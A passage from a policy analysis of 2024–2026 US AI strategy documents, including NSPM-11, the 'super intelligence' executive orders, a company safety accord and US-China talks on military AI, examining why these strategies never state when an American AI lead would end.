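| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | To lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A decisive and enduring advantage over all adversaries |
| Measure of success | Preeminence, and leadership in developing norms | None |
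| International norms | One of three objectives, with a section of its own | No mention |
| Allies | Partners in developing and governing AI | Recipients of American findings about threatening foreign AI |
| Competitors | The State Department to write guidance on engaging with them | Targets of intelligence collection; nothing on talks |
| Testing | Voluntary tests by a civilian institute, and classified tests by security agencies | Testing methods and a test range for the security agencies |
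| Limits on use | A companion framework of forbidden and high-impact uses | The Constitution, the law and the chain of command; a new governance policy within 90 days |

The Biden White House warned in 2024 that misuse of AI could "weaken the rules-based international order". In 2026 Hegseth called that order a "cloud-castle" abstraction in the introductory letter to his defence strategy. Trump therefore had no reason to keep Biden's objective on international governance, which R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* describes as building on work at the United Nations and at the AI safety summits in Bletchley and Seoul. The public text of NSPM-11 contains neither "international" nor "norms".

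NSPM-11 mentions allies in one sentence. Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, including foreign "AI governance and policies". The State Department would then work out how to engage allies and share the findings with them. Under Biden, the United States sought to write AI rules with other countries, but NSPM-11 mentions foreign rules only as a possible threat. Biden had also told defence and intelligence agencies to examine what prevented them from sharing AI models with allies, whereas the model exchanges in NSPM-11 are for American agencies.

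U.S. AI strategy no longer includes engagement with competitors. NSM-25 mentioned it only in a phrase, within an order whose deadline passed under Trump, so little practical work may have stopped. The rescission of NSM-25's "associated guidance" could matter more. Biden's companion framework required human control of nuclear decisions, a principle he and Xi later affirmed together. If the framework counts as associated guidance, as seems likely, the American rule lapsed in June 2026. Other laws and policies may well preserve the requirement, and the new governance policy could restore it. Until an official confirmed that the requirement still applied, though, China had less written assurance than before on the one AI question the two presidents had settled.

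In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that nothing replaced the framework's list of forbidden uses. It also noted that NSPM-11 refers to the rights of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum does order a governance policy, so the first objection applies most strongly to the months before that policy came out.

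Horowitz saw more continuity than change between the two memoranda. His case is good for the government's own use of AI, because both presidents wanted faster adoption, human accountability and several suppliers. The continuity does not extend to foreign policy. Some of the difference reflects scope, since Trump's officials dealt with allies and standards in the Action Plan and the export programme, and a president can negotiate with China without mentioning it in a memorandum to his security agencies. But Biden thought that security officials needed to hear about norms and competitors, and Trump left both out.

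### Whether China could live with it

| Question | National Security Strategy | National Defense Strategy | Pentagon AI strategy | NSPM-11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as success? | Absent for AI | Stated: a peace in which nobody can dominate the United States or its allies. Absent for AI | Stated for adoption: new models within 30 days. Absent for dominance | Absent |
| What is the lead for? | Stated: prosperity, influence and deterring a large war | Stated: deterrence, and a strong position in negotiations | Stated, narrowly: more lethal and efficient forces | Stated, broadly: protecting troops, sparing civilians and overmatch |
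| What place do others get? | Stated: allies spend more; China trades but may not dominate Asia | Stated: allies defend their own regions; China is a rival to deter and talk to | Stated: adversaries to outpace; allies who contribute | Stated: adversaries to stay ahead of; allies who receive findings |
| When would the lead end? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied: never, because the advantage is "enduring" |

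The official descriptions of a peace barely mention AI, and the official writing on AI does not include one. Combining the two requires deciding whether China could accept a permanent and decisive American advantage in AI as part of a decent peace.

A supporter could point out that China has accepted something similar before. Hegseth's strategy describes the American military after the Cold War as "far superior to anyone else's", and the National Security Strategy says China used those decades to get "rich and powerful". But China also spent part of that wealth on the military buildup that Hegseth's officials call historic, which suggests that it accepted American superiority only until it could contest it.

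Whether China would accept an American advantage in AI would probably depend on what it allowed the United States to do. If AI made an invasion of Taiwan hopeless and did little else, China could keep its government, its trade and its nuclear deterrent, and might find the peace tolerable. An advantage that let American forces find and destroy Chinese nuclear weapons would be much harder to accept, even if Washington promised not to use it. The words "decisive" and "any and all" cover both cases. Hegseth's officials listed strategic stability among the subjects for talks with the Chinese military. AI would fit under that heading, but they did not name it.

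## The 2026 super intelligence order, the company accord and the talks with China

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security three days before he promised the security agencies an enduring advantage in NSPM-11. He opened the order by claiming that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI because of the talent of American companies and his refusal to "stifle" them with burdensome regulation. On this account, the country was already ahead, and the government could keep it there mainly by not interfering with those companies.

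Most of the order deals with risks. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to design secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer would help the government select those partners. In that time, banks or power companies might find and repair weaknesses that the model could exploit.

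The Action Plan had described dangerous American models as a preview of what adversaries would soon have, and the June order gave officials a way to use that warning. But they have little time to do so, though a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to the approval of new drugs, yet both versions ruled out compulsory licences for models. Companies set their own release dates and may not have to delay anything to take part, so the scheme need not shorten the American lead by even a month.

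### A new name for AI

Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he made the change official in Executive Order 14434. Agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and "will not acknowledge" the old one. Existing regulations and orders keep their wording, so the official goal set in January 2025 is still "AI dominance".

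The White House said the new name better conveyed what the technology could do. Public opinion was probably a motive too. The Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. On 8 October Trump wrote on social media that anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" was "THE ENEMY".

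For now, "super intelligence" covers everything that federal law already called AI, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. This includes email spam filters. Trump told Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to send him draft legislation with a new definition within 60 days, by 28 November. Kratsios also had to advise whether the new definition should replace the existing definition of AI, and which other laws would need to change.

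No draft seems to have become public by the start of December. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not require Kratsios to publish the draft, so he may have met the deadline without releasing it.

The term "super intelligence" has not changed the goal so far, because it refers to the same technology as before. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the phrase was already a term of art. Researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability. That meaning could have changed the goal, because the first country to build such a system would have reached an identifiable point in the race. The Action Plan set no such point. But Trump wrote that today's systems already "increasingly represent" a new era of super intelligence, so the term as he uses it describes something that has begun to arrive and can't be what the country is racing towards.

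Kratsios could still define the term more narrowly, to cover only systems with some specified ability. Leadership in super intelligence would then mean reaching that level first, or holding it alone. But the order gives him little basis for such a definition. It calls for one that reflects the capabilities in its opening section, where Trump wrote of amplifying "human ingenuity" and unlocking new forms of creativity, and nobody could test a model for those.

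In the September order, Trump wrote of "limitless opportunities" for Americans in science, medicine and other fields, and did not mention dominance, a race or any rival. The administration's language may be softening, but there is less reason to mention rivals in an order about a name than in a strategy, and within weeks his treasury secretary was again talking about the American lead.

### The companies' accord

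Trump signed the order hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss the risks of AI. The same day, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The accord subjects each company to internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Crowell & Moring's summary also lists outside evaluations. Listed companies already have a similar system for their accounts, in which staff keep the books, outside auditors check them and a committee of directors deals with the auditors. But the law requires those audits and punishes false accounts, whereas Trump could call the accord only "morally binding". He said he would appoint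 someone to oversee it, but that person could do little to a company that withdrew.

Even if all six companies kept their promises, each would be supervising its own models. The commitments would be the same whether a company was two years ahead of its Chinese competitors or behind them. If an auditor or evaluator found something alarming, the commitments could make a slowdown more likely, but the company would still decide whether to wait, knowing that the other five might not.

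### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's policy. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The White House has released few details, but reporters have described the group's charter. According to a Hindustan Times summary of their accounts, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Pete Hegseth is a member, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

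The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff. Counted from the announcement, the deadline falls on about 1 February 2027. The questions reportedly include:

- what risks AI poses to finance, energy, transport, farming, water supplies and emergency services, and whether it could help cause a biological disaster
- whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards
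- what standards advanced models should meet
- how AI affects civil liberties
- what harm excessive regulation could do

None of these questions concerns the purpose of the American lead or when it might end. The last one comes closest, because officials who worry about excessive regulation usually have competition with China in mind. They could estimate how many months a given rule would take off the lead, which would help anyone deciding whether to slow down. But the question as reported covers only the harms of regulating too much, and a government weighing how to use its lead would also need to know what it might gain by giving some of it up.

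The group has the right members to go further if Trump wanted it to, since Bessent handles the talks with China and Hegseth runs the armed forces that would use the lead in AI. Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, manage risk. House Democrats were sceptical. Lori Trahan said the effort lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or just publicity.

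### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After the 2024 talks, AI was largely absent from American diplomacy with China until 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings led to agreements to improve communication about AI risks.

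Days before the September summit, officials from the two countries discussed AI as part of their trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and Bessent called the meeting "very successful". The presidents then agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct channel through which each government would alert the other to serious incidents.

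The two governments did not settle on a name for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes its claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is probably harmless while both names cover the same technology. If Congress gave "super intelligence" a narrower definition, the two governments could disagree about which systems they had promised to discuss.

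The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, so officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. As *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, Bessent said the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

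### What was said on 19 November

The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must be involved when AI makes military decisions. This is potentially much broader than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

How much broader this is depends on the wording, and Bessent gave more than one version in a single interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he spoke of not launching a major military operation without a human. If a general ordered an attack and sent drones that choose their own targets, that would satisfy the last version but break the first.

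The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of artificial intelligence and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Its account of his AI remarks does not mention the military. Until the governments publish a shared text, Bessent's description is the main evidence that China accepted a military commitment.

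Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on super intelligence. "Problem is, it may be too super", he said. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His position had shifted somewhat since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

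The United States did not offer to give up its lead in AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept it getting none. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he meant this literally, it would undercut his export programme, which offers foreign governments American cloud services that often need to run close to the customer.

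### What a standing dialogue could settle

A regular dialogue gives two governments somewhere to negotiate limits, if they ever want them. During the Cold War, for example, Washington and Moscow opened a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. The link did not cause those agreements, but experience exchanging warnings left officials better prepared to negotiate them.

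By 1972, though, the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American missile force, so each side had something to give up. In AI, the United States believes it is well ahead. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A country that is ahead has less reason to accept limits than one that is even with its rival, and the country behind may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it there.

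The effect on the United States' lead would depend on the kind of limit. The two countries could agree not to release models that help amateurs make biological weapons, or to keep humans in charge of launching attacks, and the United States could still remain ahead indefinitely. But if they agreed to cap how powerful models may become, and both stopped at the same level, the country behind would eventually reach that level and the lead would be gone. An agreement of that kind would therefore be an end-state, whether or not it was described as one.

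Some of the topics Bessent listed would be useful for either kind of limit. Governments cannot enforce a rule about dangerous models unless they have similar ways of testing what a model can do, so comparing test methods would be an early step. It would not answer the 2021 commission's objection that nobody could verify compliance, because sharing methods does not let one country inspect the other's models. The administration also opposes building anything larger on such exchanges. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September, a day before the summit with Xi was due to begin, that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

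| Question | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | The talks with China, as Trump and Bessent described them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as success? | Absent: continued leadership and dominance, with no measure | Absent | Stated for the talks: shared warnings and human control. Absent for the lead |
| What is the lead for? | Stated, broadly: national security | Stated, broadly: new achievements by Americans in science, medicine and other fields | Stated: defence against dangerous Chinese models |
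| What place do others get? | Stated, narrowly: adversaries who steal American technology. Absent for allies | Absent | Stated: China is a competitor, and a partner in managing risks |
| When would the lead end? | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### The dispute over pace

Two weeks before the September summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

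Trump rejected the idea. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and after the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He reasoned that the country would lose its lead if it slowed down.

This objection is strongest against an American slowdown that China did not join. Amodei's third step was meant to address that problem, and a government dialogue is the obvious place to attempt it. His second step also needs the government, because competitors who agreed to release products more slowly could be sued under competition law. Ferguson, whose agency enforces that law, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so its members could at least advise on what companies may lawfully agree to.

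One could doubt the motives of companies that ask for a slower race while leading it, because a coordinated slowdown might protect them from newcomers. But it would also delay the products they hope to sell. The accord shows how far most of them would go without a law. They accepted auditors and evaluators, which Trump could welcome, but the published summaries include no promise to slow down.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In late September, the same week that Trump asked the world to call all AI "super intelligence," Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term as researchers do. The bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence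 ban*. Reckless breaches of its rules would carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

The bill would also halt work on advanced AI, generally defined as a system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level at which the diffusion rule controlled model weights. Developers could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had issued safety rules. This condition is unusually concrete for American AI policy because an outsider could check whether it had been met. But meeting it would end only the pause, not the American lead, and Chinese laboratories could keep working in the meantime.

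### What the elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the ban, called for a pause on advanced AI from the first day of the new Congress.

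A pause is unlikely to become law soon. Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Rules for the most advanced models have better prospects, because members of both parties support some kind of compulsory framework. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents, along with disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. That last provision matters because a company that automated its own research might gain a large lead over every rival. Congress would learn that the race was changing, but the bill as reported would not require anyone to stop. A new cross-party House caucus similarly hopes to curb the dangers of AI without sacrificing American leadership.

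Chip exports may have a larger effect on any future bargain, and Congress could act on them before its new members arrive in January. Records released in November showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's board then reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after Trump lobbied the directors. Both events strengthened the campaign to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported the idea. One proposal, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them.

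A permanent ban in a statute would do more to make the American lead open-ended than the word "enduring" in Trump's NSPM-11. The president can now relax export controls quickly, and could offer to do so in exchange for Chinese limits on AI. If the ban became law, he would have to ask Congress first, and Chinese negotiators would know it. Supporters could reply that the ban is meant to limit the president, since it would also stop him from allowing sales of the banned chips for a share of the revenue, as Trump agreed to do with the H20 in 2025.

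Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce was set to expire on 10 January. They could agree on guardrails there without consulting Congress, as Biden did with the Lima statement. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so in the new Senate about eleven Republicans would have to join the Democrats.

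## Why the documents leave the end of the lead unstated

Between 2021 and late 2026, officials in two administrations published strategies for leading the world in AI without naming a condition under which the lead would end. Nobody in either government seems to have explained why. At least six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would weaken it |
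| --- | --- | --- |
| Such documents only assign near-term tasks | Silence in other American directives of the same kind | A directive of that kind that names an end |
| The answer is classified | Past strategies whose end the government kept secret, or a released annex with a condition in it | Former officials who say they had no plan |
| Officials disagree among themselves | Officials who give different ends, or drafts with the passage struck out | Officials who agree and still name no end |
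| Vagueness keeps bargaining options open | Offers to relax controls in return for Chinese limits | Concessions for which Washington asks nothing |
| Officials see AI as an ordinary technology, in which competition never ends | Comparisons with other industries, and doubts that any settlement is possible | Officials who expect AI to be decisive or catastrophic |
| Nobody worked the question through | Officials who say they left it to their successors | A study of how the lead should end |

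### American documents that did state an end

The Action Plan describes itself as a list of near-term tasks, which could explain why it doesn't state an end-state. But American officials named one at least three times during the contest with the Soviet Union.

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work. He promised that as control took effect, the United States would be "prepared to yield, to the extent required by each stage, national control" to the authority. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

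The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), which influenced the drafting of Biden's AI memorandum, aimed to reduce Soviet power to "limits which no longer constitute a threat to the peace" and to bring about a "basic change" in how Russia's government dealt with other countries.

In January 1983 Ronald Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD-75), *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (White House, 1983). The directive describes American policy as "not a blueprint for an open-ended, sterile confrontation with Moscow" but a search for a "stable and constructive long-term basis" for relations.

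Reagan's directive is the best comparison for the AI memoranda of 2024 and 2026, because all three were presidential instructions to the heads of departments. Like them, it was full of tasks, telling officials to tighten controls on technology with military uses, persuade allies to restrict more exports, and keep defence spending growing. Yet in nine pages it also stated what the effort was for and what Moscow could do to improve relations. So the near-term explanation works for the Action Plan but not well for the memoranda. Trump was looking beyond the near term when he promised an "enduring" advantage.

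The comparison is limited because only Baruch proposed to end an American lead. The other two described an end to the confrontation, after which the United States could have stayed ahead, although Reagan's officials wanted arms agreements that left both sides at "equal levels". Baruch also had a reason to be explicit, since he was asking foreign governments to accept his terms. That reason does not apply to an internal strategy.

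Not every Cold War paper named an end either. A later National Security Council report, from Dwight Eisenhower's last years in office, set the aim of success in "the over-all contest with the USSR for world leadership", which is about as open-ended as "global AI dominance".

### What could be in the classified annexes

The National Security Council paper of 1950 was top secret, and the government declassified it only on 27 February 1975. The White House memorandum that accompanied Reagan's directive was marked "secret" and "sensitive". Only Baruch stated his intended end-state in public. Anyone relying on public documents in 1951 could have wrongly concluded that the United States had no end-state in mind for its contest with Moscow. The same mistake is possible now, because both AI memoranda had classified annexes.

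The best evidence against a hidden plan under Biden comes from Ben Buchanan, who was the White House special adviser on AI and worked on the 2024 memorandum. After leaving office, he contacted the journalist Ezra Klein to warn that extraordinarily capable AI was coming, probably during Trump's term. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein pressed him on what the government should do. Buchanan said it was consistent to expect such systems "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He could not have revealed a classified plan, but he could have declined to answer. Instead he argued that a detailed plan would have been premature.

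If the United States had a secret end-state in mind, its diplomacy should also show signs of it. The Reagan administration told its officials to make clear to Moscow that "genuine restraint" could bring it important benefits. Nothing comparable has emerged from the American talks with China on AI. Sullivan and Bessent both kept those talks separate from the question of who leads.

The secrecy explanation is harder to test for Trump's officials because most of them are still in office and no account like Buchanan's seems to have appeared.

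### Disagreement among officials

Buchanan told Klein that export controls could slow China and create room for an American lead. He said that ideally, "in my view", the country would "spend that lead on safety" and on coordination, possibly with China, rather than rush ahead. Doing so would shrink the lead, so this is the closest any Biden official came to describing its end. The words "in my view" suggest that this was not settled policy, and the public memorandum contains nothing like it.

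Buchanan described the purpose of the lead differently a few months later. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said the lead in computing power "buys us time" and that the country would get "zero points" if it wasted that time. He mostly wanted to use it to bring AI into military and intelligence work. He feared the country would repeat the history of the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War but Germany used better in the Second. He also said he would never advise a nation to "cede preeminence in AI". Faster adoption makes a lead more useful without reducing it, so an official can support it without considering how the lead should end.

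Sullivan's remarks also appear to conflict. Three days before he left office, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, much as the world had done with nuclear weapons. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an August 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he called competition a "chronic condition" of the US-China relationship and doubted that any grand bargain could end it. The two positions are compatible if the framework covers only shared dangers and does not address who is ahead.

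Trump's officials disagreed more openly about whether to deny China chips or sell them. Settling this would not have produced an end-state, because neither side's goal has a natural limit. Those who would deny the chips want the widest possible gap in capability, and those who would sell them want as many users as possible. Disagreement therefore explains the reversals on chips better than it explains why the documents leave the end-state out.

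Axios reported that in private conversations, Biden's senior officials always returned to the subject of China and were calculating every move to keep it from getting ahead. If the report was right, those officials shared a priority but still did not say when they would have achieved it.

### Keeping options open for a bargain

The bargaining explanation has the least evidence for it. If officials were keeping quiet to preserve a concession, they should have tried to trade it for something. Trump did not publicly ask for limits on Chinese AI when he offered China the H200, or when he raised the possibility of Blackwell sales. An American offer in Miami in mid-December to relax a chip control in exchange for such limits would be strong evidence for this explanation.

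Officials can also name an end without revealing their negotiating position. Reagan's drafters wrote that better Soviet behaviour might earn "carefully calibrated positive economic signals". They did not list the signals or specify what would be exchanged for each concession, and they warned against yielding to pressure to "take the first step". Moscow could have learned what kind of change Washington wanted without learning how much Washington would offer in return.

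### Competition that never ends

Sullivan didn't regard AI as an ordinary technology. When a reporter asked him on 13 January 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he named the speed of AI rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). He told Axios that failing to manage it could spread "extremely powerful and lethal weapons".

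Jake Sullivan thought the rivalry was permanent. In a ChinaTalk interview, he called it "a defining feature of modern geopolitics". A national security adviser who thinks this way would see no reason to write an end into a strategy. Sullivan also told Walter Isaacson on PBS that it was credible that rivals could follow an AI innovation much more easily than many people expected. In that case, a country would have to keep innovating to stay ahead, and no single success would end the contest.

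This is a fair reason not to forecast the end of the rivalry, but a weaker reason not to describe tolerable terms for living with it. The Reagan administration also expected a long contest and warned that its policy was "for the long haul", yet it described the relationship it hoped to reach. In January 2026, Hegseth's officials similarly described a "decent peace", though they did not say how AI fitted into it.

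Trump's technology officials come closer to treating AI as ordinary. Kratsios would leave it to each industry's regulators, Sacks measured victory by market share, and Clayton looks to financial regulators as a model. Financial regulation has no end-state, because there will always be banks to supervise. On this view, the United States has no more reason to plan an end to its lead in AI than to plan when it will stop trying to make the best aircraft.

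This is probably the best single explanation for the Action Plan and the export programme, which are mostly industrial policy, but it doesn't fit the military documents. If an advantage in AI is "decisive", as Trump wrote in NSPM-11, a rival that comes second loses more than sales.

### A question left to successors

Buchanan told Klein that the Biden team had been building a foundation for something that was "not going to arrive during our time in office", and that the next administration would have to decide how to regulate it. He called the White House's discussions of job losses more "an intellectual exercise" than a policy one, because any serious response needed Congress. Klein was frustrated that people who predicted a historic change became vague when he asked what to do about it. A journalist who once worked for Klein replied in Understanding AI with *Nobody knows what to do about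 AGI*, whose title fairly summarizes this explanation.

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan sorted AI questions into security, economic, social and existential ones, and by existential he meant both the worst outcomes and the best. He called the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment" and said he took them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them than to deal with immediate risks. The purpose of a very large lead depends heavily on the questions he set aside, because the case for slowing down is strongest if AI could escape human control.

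Reagan's officials prepared more. According to the State Department's *Study Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group on U.S.-Soviet Relations*, officials from several agencies examined Soviet foreign policy, developments inside the country and how far outsiders could influence it before setting out an American policy in detail. Biden ordered an assessment of the American AI industry's advantage over competitors, but the public memorandum includes no order to study how that advantage should be used up or ended. The reported questions for Trump's Super Intelligence Force don't cover that either.

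Expecting a short lead can make officials think about how it will end. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, estimated that the atomic lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that only international agreements could protect the country afterwards, and their thinking shaped the proposals of 1946. The Action Plan also expected rivals to have similar capabilities soon, but concluded that America should move faster.

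Ownership may explain part of the difference. The American government had paid for the bomb and controlled the factories, so Baruch could offer to hand them over. Buchanan and Sullivan both stressed that private companies built frontier AI with little government involvement. A president could relax export controls or regulate the companies, but without new law he could not put their laboratories under an international authority.

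The evidence best supports the view that Biden's officials left the end of the lead unstated partly because they expected the rivalry to be permanent and partly because they had not finished thinking it through. Both men gave their interviews after leaving office and had reputations to protect, but admitting to having no plan does little for a reputation, so the admission is more believable. For Trump's officials, the idea that they see AI as an ordinary technology fits much of the record, but the classified military plans remain a real gap in the evidence.

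### What a stated end looks like

People outside government have been more willing to describe an end. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its own supply of chips and delaying its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition in return for a share of the benefits.

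Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different end in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had chaired the commission that wanted a lead of two chip generations. Their idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, borrows from nuclear deterrence. If one country seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, probably with cyberattacks at first and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. Because each government would expect this, none would try.

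| Question | Amodei, 2024 | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as success? | Stated: rivals stop competing and accept a share of the benefits | Stated: no country tries to gain sole control |
| What is the lead for? | Stated: military superiority, and benefits to offer others | Stated: economic and military strength, short of dominance |
| What place do others get? | Stated: democracies form the coalition; everyone else may join on its terms | Stated: rivals restrain one another and keep dangerous AI from terrorists |
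| When would the lead end? | Stated for the contest: when rivals take the offer. The lead may last | Implied: a lead has to stop short of the point at which rivals would attack |

Neither proposal contains a date or a number of chips, but each gives a rival something to respond to, which is enough to make it clearer than the official strategies.

They have serious weaknesses as policy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a year that Chinese leaders remember for the collapse of the Soviet Union. A government that gave up competing would also have to trust the coalition to keep sharing afterwards. Buchanan told Klein that he could agree with a lot in the essay, but he was discussing its account of AI's benefits.

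Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know when a rival is close to success. Satellites can spot a new data centre but not an improvement in software, so a government might strike too late or on a false alarm. The sabotage might also start a war. Even if the proposal is wrong about the details, it points to a problem for American policy, because a public promise of "unchallenged" dominance could tempt a rival to attack early.

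### The case that silence is dangerous

The simplest argument is that a rival who doesn't know the aim has to prepare for the worst one. Buchanan's academic work dealt with this problem, the security dilemma, in which measures one country considers defensive look threatening to another. He told Klein that refusing to sell China the most advanced chips was not a declaration of a cold war, though he supposed the two countries misunderstood each other at some level. Klein replied that China understood perfectly well, since almost everyone in Washington wanted to get to the most powerful AI first.

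If Klein is right, a clearer statement of the same aim would not reassure anyone. The argument therefore holds only if American officials would settle for less than Chinese planners fear. Sullivan probably would have, since he wanted guardrails and did not seek to end the rivalry. It is harder to tell whether an administration that promises a decisive advantage over "any and all adversaries" would.

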